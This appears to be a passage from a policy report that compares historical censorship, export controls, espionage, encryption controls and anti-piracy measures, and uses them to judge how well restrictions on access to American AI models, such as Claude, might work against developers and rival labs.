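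Most of the new listeners came from other Western stations, and total listening rose only slightly. Jamming had therefore mainly kept people from the station the leadership disliked most, and had done less to keep them from foreign radio as a whole. Ligachev and Chebrikov had sought a similar result in 1986, when they proposed to stop jamming the BBC and the Voice of America and use the freed transmitters to jam Radio Liberty and a few other stations.

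### Typescripts, cassettes and video tapes

Unlike a broadcast, which was gone once heard, a banned text or song could circulate for years if people were willing to copy it. Soviet readers called such home-made publications samizdat, or "self-published" work, and they were usually made with a typewriter and carbon paper. The songwriter Alexander Galich sang that an Erika typewriter could make four copies, and that this was enough.

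Retyping with carbon paper was enough to keep a text in circulation, but it was slow. A typist who made five legible copies at once and typed six pages an hour would need 50 hours for a 300-page novel. A thousand copies would take 10,000 hours. The last carbon copy was also faint, and anyone who retyped it added new mistakes.

States restricted copying by controlling the equipment. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers locked up, and from 1983 Romania made owners register their typewriters with the police and supply a sample of the type. Soviet courts could also imprison people for spreading such texts. If the police found one typescript in a search, a fifth of the typist's output for a week might be lost.

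Tape recorders made copying much easier. People recorded banned singers at private concerts and passed the tapes on, a practice known as magnitizdat. Making a copy took only as long as playing the tape, but each copy sounded slightly worse than the tape it was made from. If each round of copying adds the same amount of noise, the nth successive copy has n times the noise power of the first, and its ratio of music to noise is 10 log₁₀ n decibels lower. By the tenth copy, the ratio is 10 decibels lower and the high notes have faded as well.

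Video tapes had the same weakness and needed far more expensive machines. In 1980s Romania a video recorder could cost as much as a car, so neighbours gathered in one flat to watch. The translator Irina Nistor dubbed thousands of smuggled foreign films, and her voice became famous across the country. Making a hundred copies of a two-hour film took 200 hours of recording. An organised group could do this in 20 hours with ten machines, but a family could not.

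Radio made up for some of this. Radio Liberty read samizdat on the air, so once a single typescript reached the West, millions of Soviet listeners could hear it without anyone retyping it. Johnson and Parta's *Cold War International Broadcasting* also credits magnitizdat with bringing banned Soviet music to a wide public.

The evidence on how many people read samizdat is much weaker than the evidence on radio audiences. Surviving typescripts and court files show what circulated and what the police found, but not how many people read each text. The people best placed to describe samizdat were those who made it, and they naturally remember it as important.

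### North Korea's control of the device

Digital files can be copied without retyping or the noise that copying adds to tapes, so a South Korean drama on a memory stick is as good after a hundred copies as it was at the start. North Korea has responded by controlling the devices that play such files.

*Compromising Connectivity* (Kretchun, Lee and Tuohy, 2017) examines how this works on state-approved phones and tablets. Approved files carry a digital signature from the government, and files a user makes, such as photographs, carry the signature of that user's own device. The operating system refuses to open any file that has neither signature, so a phone won't play an unapproved film copied from a neighbour.

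The devices also record how people use them. One program periodically takes screenshots that the user can view but not delete. An inspector can therefore see what has been on the phone, and the user is reminded of this whenever she opens the program. Police groups carry out searches in homes and on the street.

This chokepoint is available only to a government that controls which devices people can buy and what software runs on them. It also blocks ordinary uses, since a phone that rejects a foreign film also rejects a family photograph from another phone. People who want to watch foreign films have reason to keep an older or unapproved player. Kretchun and colleagues found that the new approved phones were in some ways less useful for this purpose than the simpler equipment they replaced.

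A 2020 North Korean law punishes watching South Korean programmes with long terms in labour camps and allows the death penalty for distributing them on a large scale. In September 2025 the United Nations human rights office reported that surveillance in the country had become more pervasive over the previous decade. It based the report on more than 300 interviews with people who had left, and witnesses described public executions for distributing foreign material.

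Many North Koreans have watched foreign videos anyway. In 2024 South Korea's unification ministry reported that over four-fifths of the refugees it surveyed who had left between 2016 and 2020 had seen them. Refugees are a poor sample of the population, because many came from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled goods arrive first, and foreign films may have encouraged some of them to leave. Few people have escaped since North Korea sealed that border in 2020, so it is even less clear how well the controls have worked since then.

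### Cuba's weekly package

Every week in Cuba, unofficial compilers put together about a terabyte of films, television series, music, software and classified advertisements. Couriers carried it across the island on hard drives, and households paid a dollar or two to copy what they wanted onto memory sticks. In the mid-2010s few Cubans had internet access at home, and downloading a terabyte at one megabit per second would have taken about three months.

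Much of the material in the package was foreign, and hardly anyone had paid for the rights. The government complained about the package's quality and launched a rival with more educational content, but largely left the distributors alone. *El Paquete Semanal* (Dye, Nemer and colleagues, 2018) describes the package as a human-run substitute for the internet, with its own jobs and routines.

The compilers generally left out pornography and criticism of the government because they did not want to lose the business. Cuba therefore had some control over content without inspecting anyone's devices, but only over the political material it cared about most, and foreign entertainment spread freely. North Korea could not accept the same arrangement because it treats foreign soap operas as a political threat.

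### China's filter and the students who ignored a way through

China controls its internet connections to the rest of the world through a few state-owned companies. Equipment on those connections blocks foreign sites based on their addresses or signs of forbidden content. Chinese platforms also remove unwelcome posts from their own services. The filter has never blocked everything, and people with some money and patience can usually get past it.

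In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that incomplete censorship is less of a failure than it looks. She distinguishes censorship through fear, which threatens people with punishment, from censorship through friction, which makes information slower or more expensive to reach. Threatening millions of people is difficult and alerts them that the state is hiding something, whereas they can easily mistake friction for a bad connection. A person only slightly interested in a foreign newspaper gives up when the page won't load and reads something else.

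The argument therefore depends on how much people want the censored material. Chen and Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months, which removed the expense and most of the inconvenience. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

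Other students got the same free access plus temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including paid quizzes whose answers they could find there. These students began reading it and continued after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that Chinese media had suppressed, became more critical of the government and were more willing to pay for access when the free period ended.

So the students' demand for foreign news was low, but it could change. Many of them apparently did not know that the news was worth the trouble until someone gave them a reason to try it. That supports Roberts's premise, but it also means that the filter was not the only thing keeping them away, since they stayed away even when they had a way through it. The experiment was limited to news and to students at elite universities, who passed only a little of what they learned on to their roommates.

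At the end of September 2014, as protesters filled central Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people on the mainland had been using to share photos of food, fashion and holidays. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that roughly half of these users stayed on Instagram. Millions of people acquired tools to get past the filter, and many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

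Most of them had shown no interest in politics before. Once past the filter, some began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, follow Chinese dissidents and discuss the protests. The government's attempt to stop pictures of Hong Kong from spreading gave many people a reason to learn how to reach other blocked material.

Friction is weaker in such cases because users know what they have lost. They had friends, photographs and habits on Instagram that no Chinese service could replace overnight. They also noticed the block at once, whereas someone who has never used a site does not miss it. A government that wants friction to work should therefore block a service before it becomes popular, or let it get worse gradually.

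### Would friction stop a developer?

A programmer who wants Claude is not much like a student who might glance at a foreign newspaper. She knows which tool she wants and can tell by the end of the day whether it helped. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Someone has reason to get round a control when

n(b − f) > c

where n is the number of times she expects to use the tool, b is what each use is worth to her beyond the best permitted alternative, f is the extra trouble each time, and c is the one-off cost of finding a way in.

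A control that turns away nearly all casual readers can have little effect on someone who gains much more from access. In an example with invented values, c is $30. A newspaper reader who looks at a blocked site 20 times a year and values each visit at 10 cents gains only $2, so he does not bother. A programmer who gains $5 on each of 230 working days gains $1,150. Even if the control costs her $2 a day in slow or failed requests, she still gains $690, which is far more than c.

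ChatGPT use was high among scientists in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, which supports the same conclusion. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 took away a service people already used, much as China's block of Instagram did. Anthropic's ownership rule did the same to companies that had been buying Claude openly.

But b is the advantage over the best permitted alternative, so it can shrink if that alternative improves. If a Chinese model does nearly as well, the programmer's gain may fall from $5 a day to less than the $2 of trouble, and she will stop looking for a way around the restriction. China's own web companies made its filter more effective in this way, because users who could not reach Google had a usable domestic search engine. Many programmers on OpenRouter choose Chinese models even though American ones are available there, so they evidently find the Chinese models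 good enough for the price.

For a company, f also includes the risk of a leak through a reseller, which may be enough to deter a bank. A rival AI laboratory runs the same risk but has far more to gain, because it can train on the outputs. Friction will therefore probably drive away casual users first and leave a smaller group with the strongest reasons to persist, including the laboratories that American developers most want to keep out.

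## Embargoed technology and industrial espionage in the Cold War

The Soviet arms industry wanted Western machine tools and computers badly enough to lie and steal for them, so minor obstacles that might deter a casual user would not have stopped it. The United States and its allies tried to deny it these goods altogether. In November 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which coordinated their embargoes on the Soviet bloc from Paris until March 1994.

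### An embargo by gentlemen's agreement

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. West Germany, Japan and most of the rest of NATO joined within four years, and Australia followed in 1989, as the political scientist Michael Mastanduno notes. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members agreed on what to restrict, but each enforced the restrictions under its own laws, and CoCom could not punish a member that failed to do so.

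At first, American aid kept Western Europe in the arrangement. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the Eastern bloc. US law allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the bloc, though it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat of cutting off aid had lost much of its force.

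CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. It banned some goods, allowed others up to a quota, and allowed a third group if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the number of banned items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 149 by 1976.

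CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, including decisions to take items off the list. A 1987 panel, in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, wanted to keep the veto over additions but thought the veto over removals did harm. It reasoned that a government that no longer believed in a control would claim to support it but enforce it laxly. Officials in Europe and Asia also told the panel that the list was far longer than CoCom could police.

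A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception. CoCom members considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and refused 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those cases. The small number of refusals understates the effect of the controls. In 1976 CoCom approved exports worth $162 million and refused $24 million, while applicants withdrew requests worth another $187 million, some presumably because they expected a refusal. Other companies never applied. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members agreed to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

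The United States had a stricter list of its own, which sometimes only shifted sales to suppliers in other countries. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A multilateral embargo can fail because the buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose 20 companies in the member countries can make a machine, and each has a 98 per cent chance of refusing every illegal order. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

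In the early 1980s, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links wanted milling machines that could cut large submarine propellers very smoothly, because smoother propellers make less noise. It found a supplier in Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes.

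Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, simpler than the machines it actually shipped, for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for the simpler model. Both governments approved the exports based on these descriptions. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines as well, disguised as drilling machines.

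By one account, CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of the small Japanese trading firm that had brokered it, after he tried to blackmail his colleagues. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, several times the value of both contracts. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

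Toshiba Machine undoubtedly broke the embargo, but it is hard to say how much quieter its machines made the Soviet fleet. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the Soviet Union had also bought similar machines elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found French, British, Italian and West German firms sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Some of the machinery helped make submarine propellers.

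### Why Soviet computers lagged

It is just as hard to say how far the embargo held back Soviet computing. The Soviet Union was clearly behind. Its Ryad computers were close copies of the IBM 360, an American series introduced in 1964. In the 1970s Time reported that the fastest Ryad design, not yet in use, could perform 1.5 million operations per second, against 12 million for the American Cyber 76. But the embargo, poor organisation of the Soviet computer industry, or both could have caused this lag.

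A case in which the embargo failed helps to separate these causes. KGB agents had apparently taken an IBM 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s, so Soviet engineers had the machine they wanted to copy. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, they hoped that copying would save time and money, but the programme still ran at least three years late. Lack of access to the design was clearly not the only obstacle.

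*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, an American study of technology exports, made the same kind of comparison across the economy. Most imported technology went to sectors that were already behind, and they absorbed it poorly for much the same political and economic reasons that had held them back. High-technology imports had not visibly made the Soviets better at innovating. Where imports had so little effect, a looser embargo would not have helped the Soviets much.

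Analysts could also look for faults that an embargo could not have caused, such as the poor installation support, slow maintenance and lack of user feedback described in the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*. Part of the delay began earlier. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates a major Soviet reassessment of the value of computers to the late 1950s, and Soviet views took about another dozen years to come close to those of other developed countries.

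The embargo probably mattered more for the tools needed to make chips. The CIA blamed part of the computer lag on weaknesses in Soviet microelectronics and test equipment. It gave mainly domestic reasons for those weaknesses too, but a badly managed chip factory has a second problem if it can't legally import the best equipment. The two problems can also make each other worse, because a badly run factory is less able to make do without a missing part.

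This evidence supports a judgement about causes, but it does not show how many years CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how the same planned economy would have done with free access to Western equipment. The 1987 panel called CoCom a "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" instrument, but it was judging how well CoCom controlled exports, not how long the controls delayed the Soviet Union.

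Computers soon became harder to control. According to AP (1988), the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found that curbs on many computers and components had become virtually unenforceable. The council recommended concentrating on supercomputers and the most advanced manufacturing processes. A later National Academies panel explained that ordinary computers were becoming cheap, interchangeable goods with many manufacturers. Governments could still monitor the suppliers of supercomputers.

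### Measuring what East Germany's spies achieved

Data on stolen know-how are much better than data on embargoed goods because the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, recorded the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. The database survived the end of the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to estimate what the spying was worth.

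The database contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, sent by 2,968 informants, half of whom sent four items or fewer. Stasi evaluators had given each item keywords, and the economists assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could match to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output that its quantities of labour and capital do not explain:

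A = Y / (K^0.33 × L^0.67)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. If two factories have the same staff and equipment but one produces twice as much, its A is twice as high. The gap for an industry is the logarithm of West Germany's A divided by East Germany's. The main estimate was:

change in gap over the next three years = −0.049 × inflow − 0.024 × patent gap − 0.589 × present gap + industry and year effects

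The inflow is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of the industry's output. Patents are a proxy for ordinary research because there are no comparable figures on research spending. The last two terms account for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the inflow (1.4) reduced the gap by about 0.07, or roughly 7 per cent.

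The Stasi chose where to spy, which could distort this result. If it had favoured industries that were about to catch up anyway, the spying would look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis, first using only differences in spying due to informants already active in 1970, then only those due to informants who had stopped reporting. Both estimates of the benefit were larger than the original one.

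They also checked whether the inflow predicted changes in 18 other developed countries' productivity relative to West Germany's, which it should not have, because East Germany did not share its secrets with those countries. The combined estimate was −0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same simplified test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin of error around −0.015 is wide enough to include −0.038.

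The Stasi gave a rating of very valuable to only 2.8 per cent of the items it assessed, and these had by far the largest estimated effect. Industries close to the West German level gained the most. For the quarter of cases with the widest gaps with West Germany, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because East German engineers in those industries could not use what they were given.

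| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers, electronics and office machines | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

In electronics, then, East Germany fell further behind even with the spies' help, though by much less than it would have without them. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) gave a higher overall estimate in the published version of the study, concluding that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower without the espionage. A reduction of that size would have raised the overall multiple for 1989 in the table from 2.9 to about 3.3.

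### Why the gap stayed open

Two things limited how far a steady supply of secrets could help East Germany catch up with West Germany. West Germany kept inventing, so some of the secrets East Germany obtained each year only replaced knowledge that had gone out of date. And as the gap narrowed, East Germany had less left to learn through the other channels that help a lagging country catch up.

The 2017 estimates for East Germany alone show how this works. An average inflow added about 0.041 to the logarithm of productivity every three years, but about half of any earlier gain faded over the same period. If b is the total gain from spying, then

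next b = 0.50 × b + 0.041

The gain from spying, b, rises from zero to 0.041 after three years, 0.062 after six and 0.072 after nine, and levels off at about 0.082. Even with this gain, the gap in 1989 was 1.06. To close it, East Germany would have needed about fourteen times as much information, all of it as useful as the average item it already received. By the same formula, half the gain would disappear within three years if the spying stopped.

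The spying also displaced East German research. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow of information was associated with about 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, half the usual number. West German patenting showed no such change. Research may have fallen less than patenting, because companies would have difficulty patenting designs copied from IBM. In the 2017 simulation, allowing for the lost patents reduces the estimated benefit of espionage by about a quarter.

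Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, reached a harsher conclusion. *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) quotes her view that a scientific establishment built on "pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader". Macrakis judged the programme mainly by whether it could help East Germany overtake the West, while the economists asked how much further behind the country would have been without it. Meyersson himself, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

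Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit of East Germany's industrial espionage at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service reportedly spent only tens of millions of marks a year on operations. That spending figure does not include what factories spent on turning documents into products. In 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The spies delivered material in 1988, but the company still needed the equipment and skill to manufacture such chips.

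### Machines, files and the ability to use them

The milling machines in Leningrad needed servicing after delivery. Kongsberg's deal included a five-year service agreement, and computer specialists worked inside the factory. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine over the parts and software it supplied after the sale, since too much time had passed to prosecute the sale itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A government can keep hindering the owner of an embargoed machine by cutting off service and spare parts. Today's chip controls can also hinder owners of AI chips to some extent, because the chips wear out and need replacing, but model weights do not wear out, and a new owner can run them without the developer's help.

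The Soviet bloc's economic system is the other major difference. Stolen technology often led the Soviet Union into technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). Chinese AI developers compete for customers and trail the frontier by months. If the East German pattern holds for them, they should gain more from know-how obtained through distillation than most East German factories gained from stolen documents. But they also depend on it less, because they can read the same published research and download the same open-weight models as American developers, whereas East Germany had little trade with the West to learn from.

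## Encryption software and pirated files: earlier controls on digital copies

In the 1990s the United States controlled encryption software with the same kind of export licence used for heavy machinery. Customs officers can stop a 220-tonne milling machine, but encryption software fitted on a floppy disk, and anyone with a copy could duplicate it for almost nothing. Film studios and software companies have had the same problem with pirated copies of their work, and have tried blocking websites and cutting off sellers' payments. Researchers have measured the results of these efforts far better than those of the encryption controls.

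### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys per second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 12 seconds, and every 128-bit key more than 10²⁰ years.

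Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports under the rules for weapons. Its Munitions List covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. That department allowed exports of software with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user obtain the key. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* explains that special encryption controls applied to products that kept messages secret, but not to products that only verified identity or prevented piracy.

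According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the two main purposes of the controls on encryption were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence the products that American companies developed. Officials did not expect to hold encryption back for ever, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run.

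The best-known leak came in 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years as a possible arms exporter, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

Books did not need an export licence because the rules exempted published material. In 1994 the State Department decided that the textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country freely but that a disk containing the code printed in it could not. PGP's supporters used this distinction. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages to rebuild a newer version. The work took over a thousand hours but only had to be done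 once.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge agreed that source code was a form of speech. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it let officials block speech in advance. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first and there was no final ruling on the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reviews other First Amendment challenges, which had mixed results.

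### What foreign customers could buy instead

In 1999 researchers at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*). That was 149 more than an earlier survey had listed in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers considered foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

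The German company Brokat owed much of its success to American export controls. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a US government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls probably cost American companies sales of other banking software too.

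The count shows that a determined buyer had plenty of suppliers, but it does not measure how many people used their products. The growth since 1997 is also uncertain, because some of the 149 products added to the count may already have existed then. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. It said the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. People abroad could therefore find strong encryption if they looked for it, but it often did not come with the software they already used.

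### Weak versions that outlived the rules

American companies typically made one version of their software with strong encryption for customers at home and another with weak encryption for export. A bank's web server had to work with both, so programmers built "export-grade" options into the standard procedure browsers and servers use to agree on how to encrypt a connection. Many servers still supported these options after the rules changed in 2000 because they seemed harmless.

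The browser and server use a public key to agree on a secret key, which then encrypts the data. Public keys need many more bits than secret keys for the same strength, and the export rules had limited them to 512 bits.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of a connection, such as a café's wireless network, could make the server offer its old 512-bit key. A programming error made many browsers accept this key even though they had not requested it. By then, breaking such a key took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including one belonging to the NSA.

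Two months later, researchers disclosed a similar flaw called Logjam. It was in the design of the procedure, so even software without programming errors was at risk. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

It is not publicly known whether anyone used these flaws against real targets. But fifteen years after the controls ended, Americans were exposed to weaknesses their government had intended only for foreigners.

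### Failure or delay

The administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a government review, and programmers could post free source code online after notifying officials. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the government kept the review before sale, a reporting system, and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

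Opponents of the controls made two arguments that seem to conflict. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998) argued that the controls were futile because encryption products were available from foreign suppliers. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (Global Internet Liberty Campaign, 1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. Both can be right, because the controls did little to stop someone from installing PGP but did affect the browser that came with a new computer.

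Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in the mid-1990s, and for about the next five years most foreign users of standard browsers had weak encryption while Americans could get the strong version. The controls therefore partly succeeded in their stated aim of delay. But the delay mainly affected people with no particular reason to hide anything, which was much more useful to an intelligence agency collecting ordinary traffic in bulk than to one following a careful spy or criminal.

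Cost, slow computers and lack of interest evidently delayed the spread of encryption too, not just the controls. Google made encrypted connections the default for Gmail only in 2010, and encryption did not reach half of the web pages people loaded until about 2017.

The controls also made it harder for American programmers to work with foreigners on free software. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) focuses on this problem. Netscape had to remove the encryption from its browser's source code before publishing it in 1998. Together with the lost sales and the flaws of 2015, this burden was a lot of harm to accept for a few years' delay in everyday products.

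### Blocking one pirate site or many

The best evidence on blocking comes from Britain. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The blocks made the pirated files harder to reach but did not remove them from the internet.

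Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used data from a company that pays people to let it record which websites they visit. For the 2014 blocks they had monthly records for 24,620 people, but for the earlier ones they had only averages for ten groups. The blocks applied to nearly everyone in the country, so there was no ordinary control group. The researchers instead compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, their model for 2014 was:

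log(expected visits) = personal level + a × after + b × after × earlier visits to blocked sites

Here "after" is 1 once the blocks are in place and 0 before. The coefficient a measures changes that affected everyone, such as the growth of Netflix, and b measures the further change for each monthly visit a person used to make to the blocked sites. For visits to paid streaming sites, b was 0.0104. Someone who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites therefore used paid sites about 11 per cent more than they would have without the blocks.

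| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Down 80 to 95% | Up for torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Down 80 to 90% | Down for cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Down 88% | Down | Up 7 to 12% |

Torrent sites help users fetch files from each other, while cyberlockers store the files on their own servers. The increases in the last column are averages for people who had used the blocked sites. They are small in absolute terms, since the 2014 figure is roughly one more viewing session per person every four to six months.

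When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users could turn to other sites they already knew. Blocking many sites at once made it more likely that a user would have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk downloading a virus. The added difficulty of finding files explains the 2013 results better than a general fear of piracy, which Danaher and colleagues also considered. Visits to cyberlockers fell, and several of the blocked sites had listed links to files on cyberlockers. Visits to torrent sites did not fall, as they should have if the blocks had frightened people away from all piracy.

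The comparison between years has a weakness, because the legal alternatives to piracy also changed. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, only a few months before the first block, and was better known by 2013, which could explain part of the difference.

The effect on piracy is less certain than the effect on paid viewing. People classed as heavy users because of three busy months will tend to use pirate sites less afterwards, with or without a block. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier account of the 2014 blocks by Smith, one of the same researchers, reported a 22 per cent fall in total piracy among affected users. The 2020 article makes no claim about the size of the fall on unblocked sites, because heavier users' visits to those sites were already declining before the blocks.

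The researchers observed only the three months after each block, and users may have found new sites later. The American film industry's trade association also funded their research centre, though they say it had no control over the work. Such gains can also fade. The researchers cite a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court. It raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to their old level once enforcement weakened.

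### Why thousands of sellers share a few banks

Online sellers of counterfeit goods can replace a blocked website within minutes, but replacing a bank is much harder. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind spam from the advertisement to the delivered product. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, placed more than 100 orders for medicines, software and imitation luxury goods, and worked with a card issuer to identify the banks that received the money.

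The 76 purchases with payment data went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for over 60 per cent.

The market has fewer participants at each stage. Many independent spammers send the advertisements, but they work on commission for a few dozen sales programmes, which run the shops and collect the money. Each programme needs a bank to accept card payments on its behalf. That bank is liable for refunds if the seller disappears, so few banks will take on such risky customers. The banks in turn depend on Visa and Mastercard, because most Western buyers carry their cards.

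Sellers could get a new web address for as little as a dollar, but a new bank account took days or weeks. To protect themselves, banks also commonly held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A hypothetical programme with sales of $1 million a month would have $600,000 on deposit after six months, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

Brand owners and card networks soon tested whether this was a real weakness. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for about two years. During that time, companies whose goods were being counterfeited made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to the card networks. A large software company began systematically reporting such accounts in November 2011. According to the paper, this campaign decimated card sales of counterfeit software.

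Less thorough campaigns against unlicensed pharmacies had weaker effects. Some programmes closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer attempted purchases went through. Several surviving programmes found other banks, including the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. McCoy and colleagues also warn that some sellers had learned to recognise test purchases, so a refused order did not always mean a seller had lost its bank.

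Sellers can also switch to a payment method that no bank controls, but their customers may not follow. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service moved to Bitcoin. Customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

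Payment controls can be effective without a new law, which is also a reason to be wary of them. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) recounts how copyright and trademark owners failed to get Congress or the courts to make card companies enforce their rights. The executive branch then helped to secure a voluntary agreement under which payment companies cut off sellers after a complaint. A wrongly accused seller can therefore lose its income without a court hearing the case.

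### Resellers and Chinese payment apps

Unauthorised resellers of American AI models are also scattered, but only a few companies process payments to those in China. Alipay and WeChat Pay handle most mobile payments there, and both require users to register under their real names, so they could probably identify many of the sellers.

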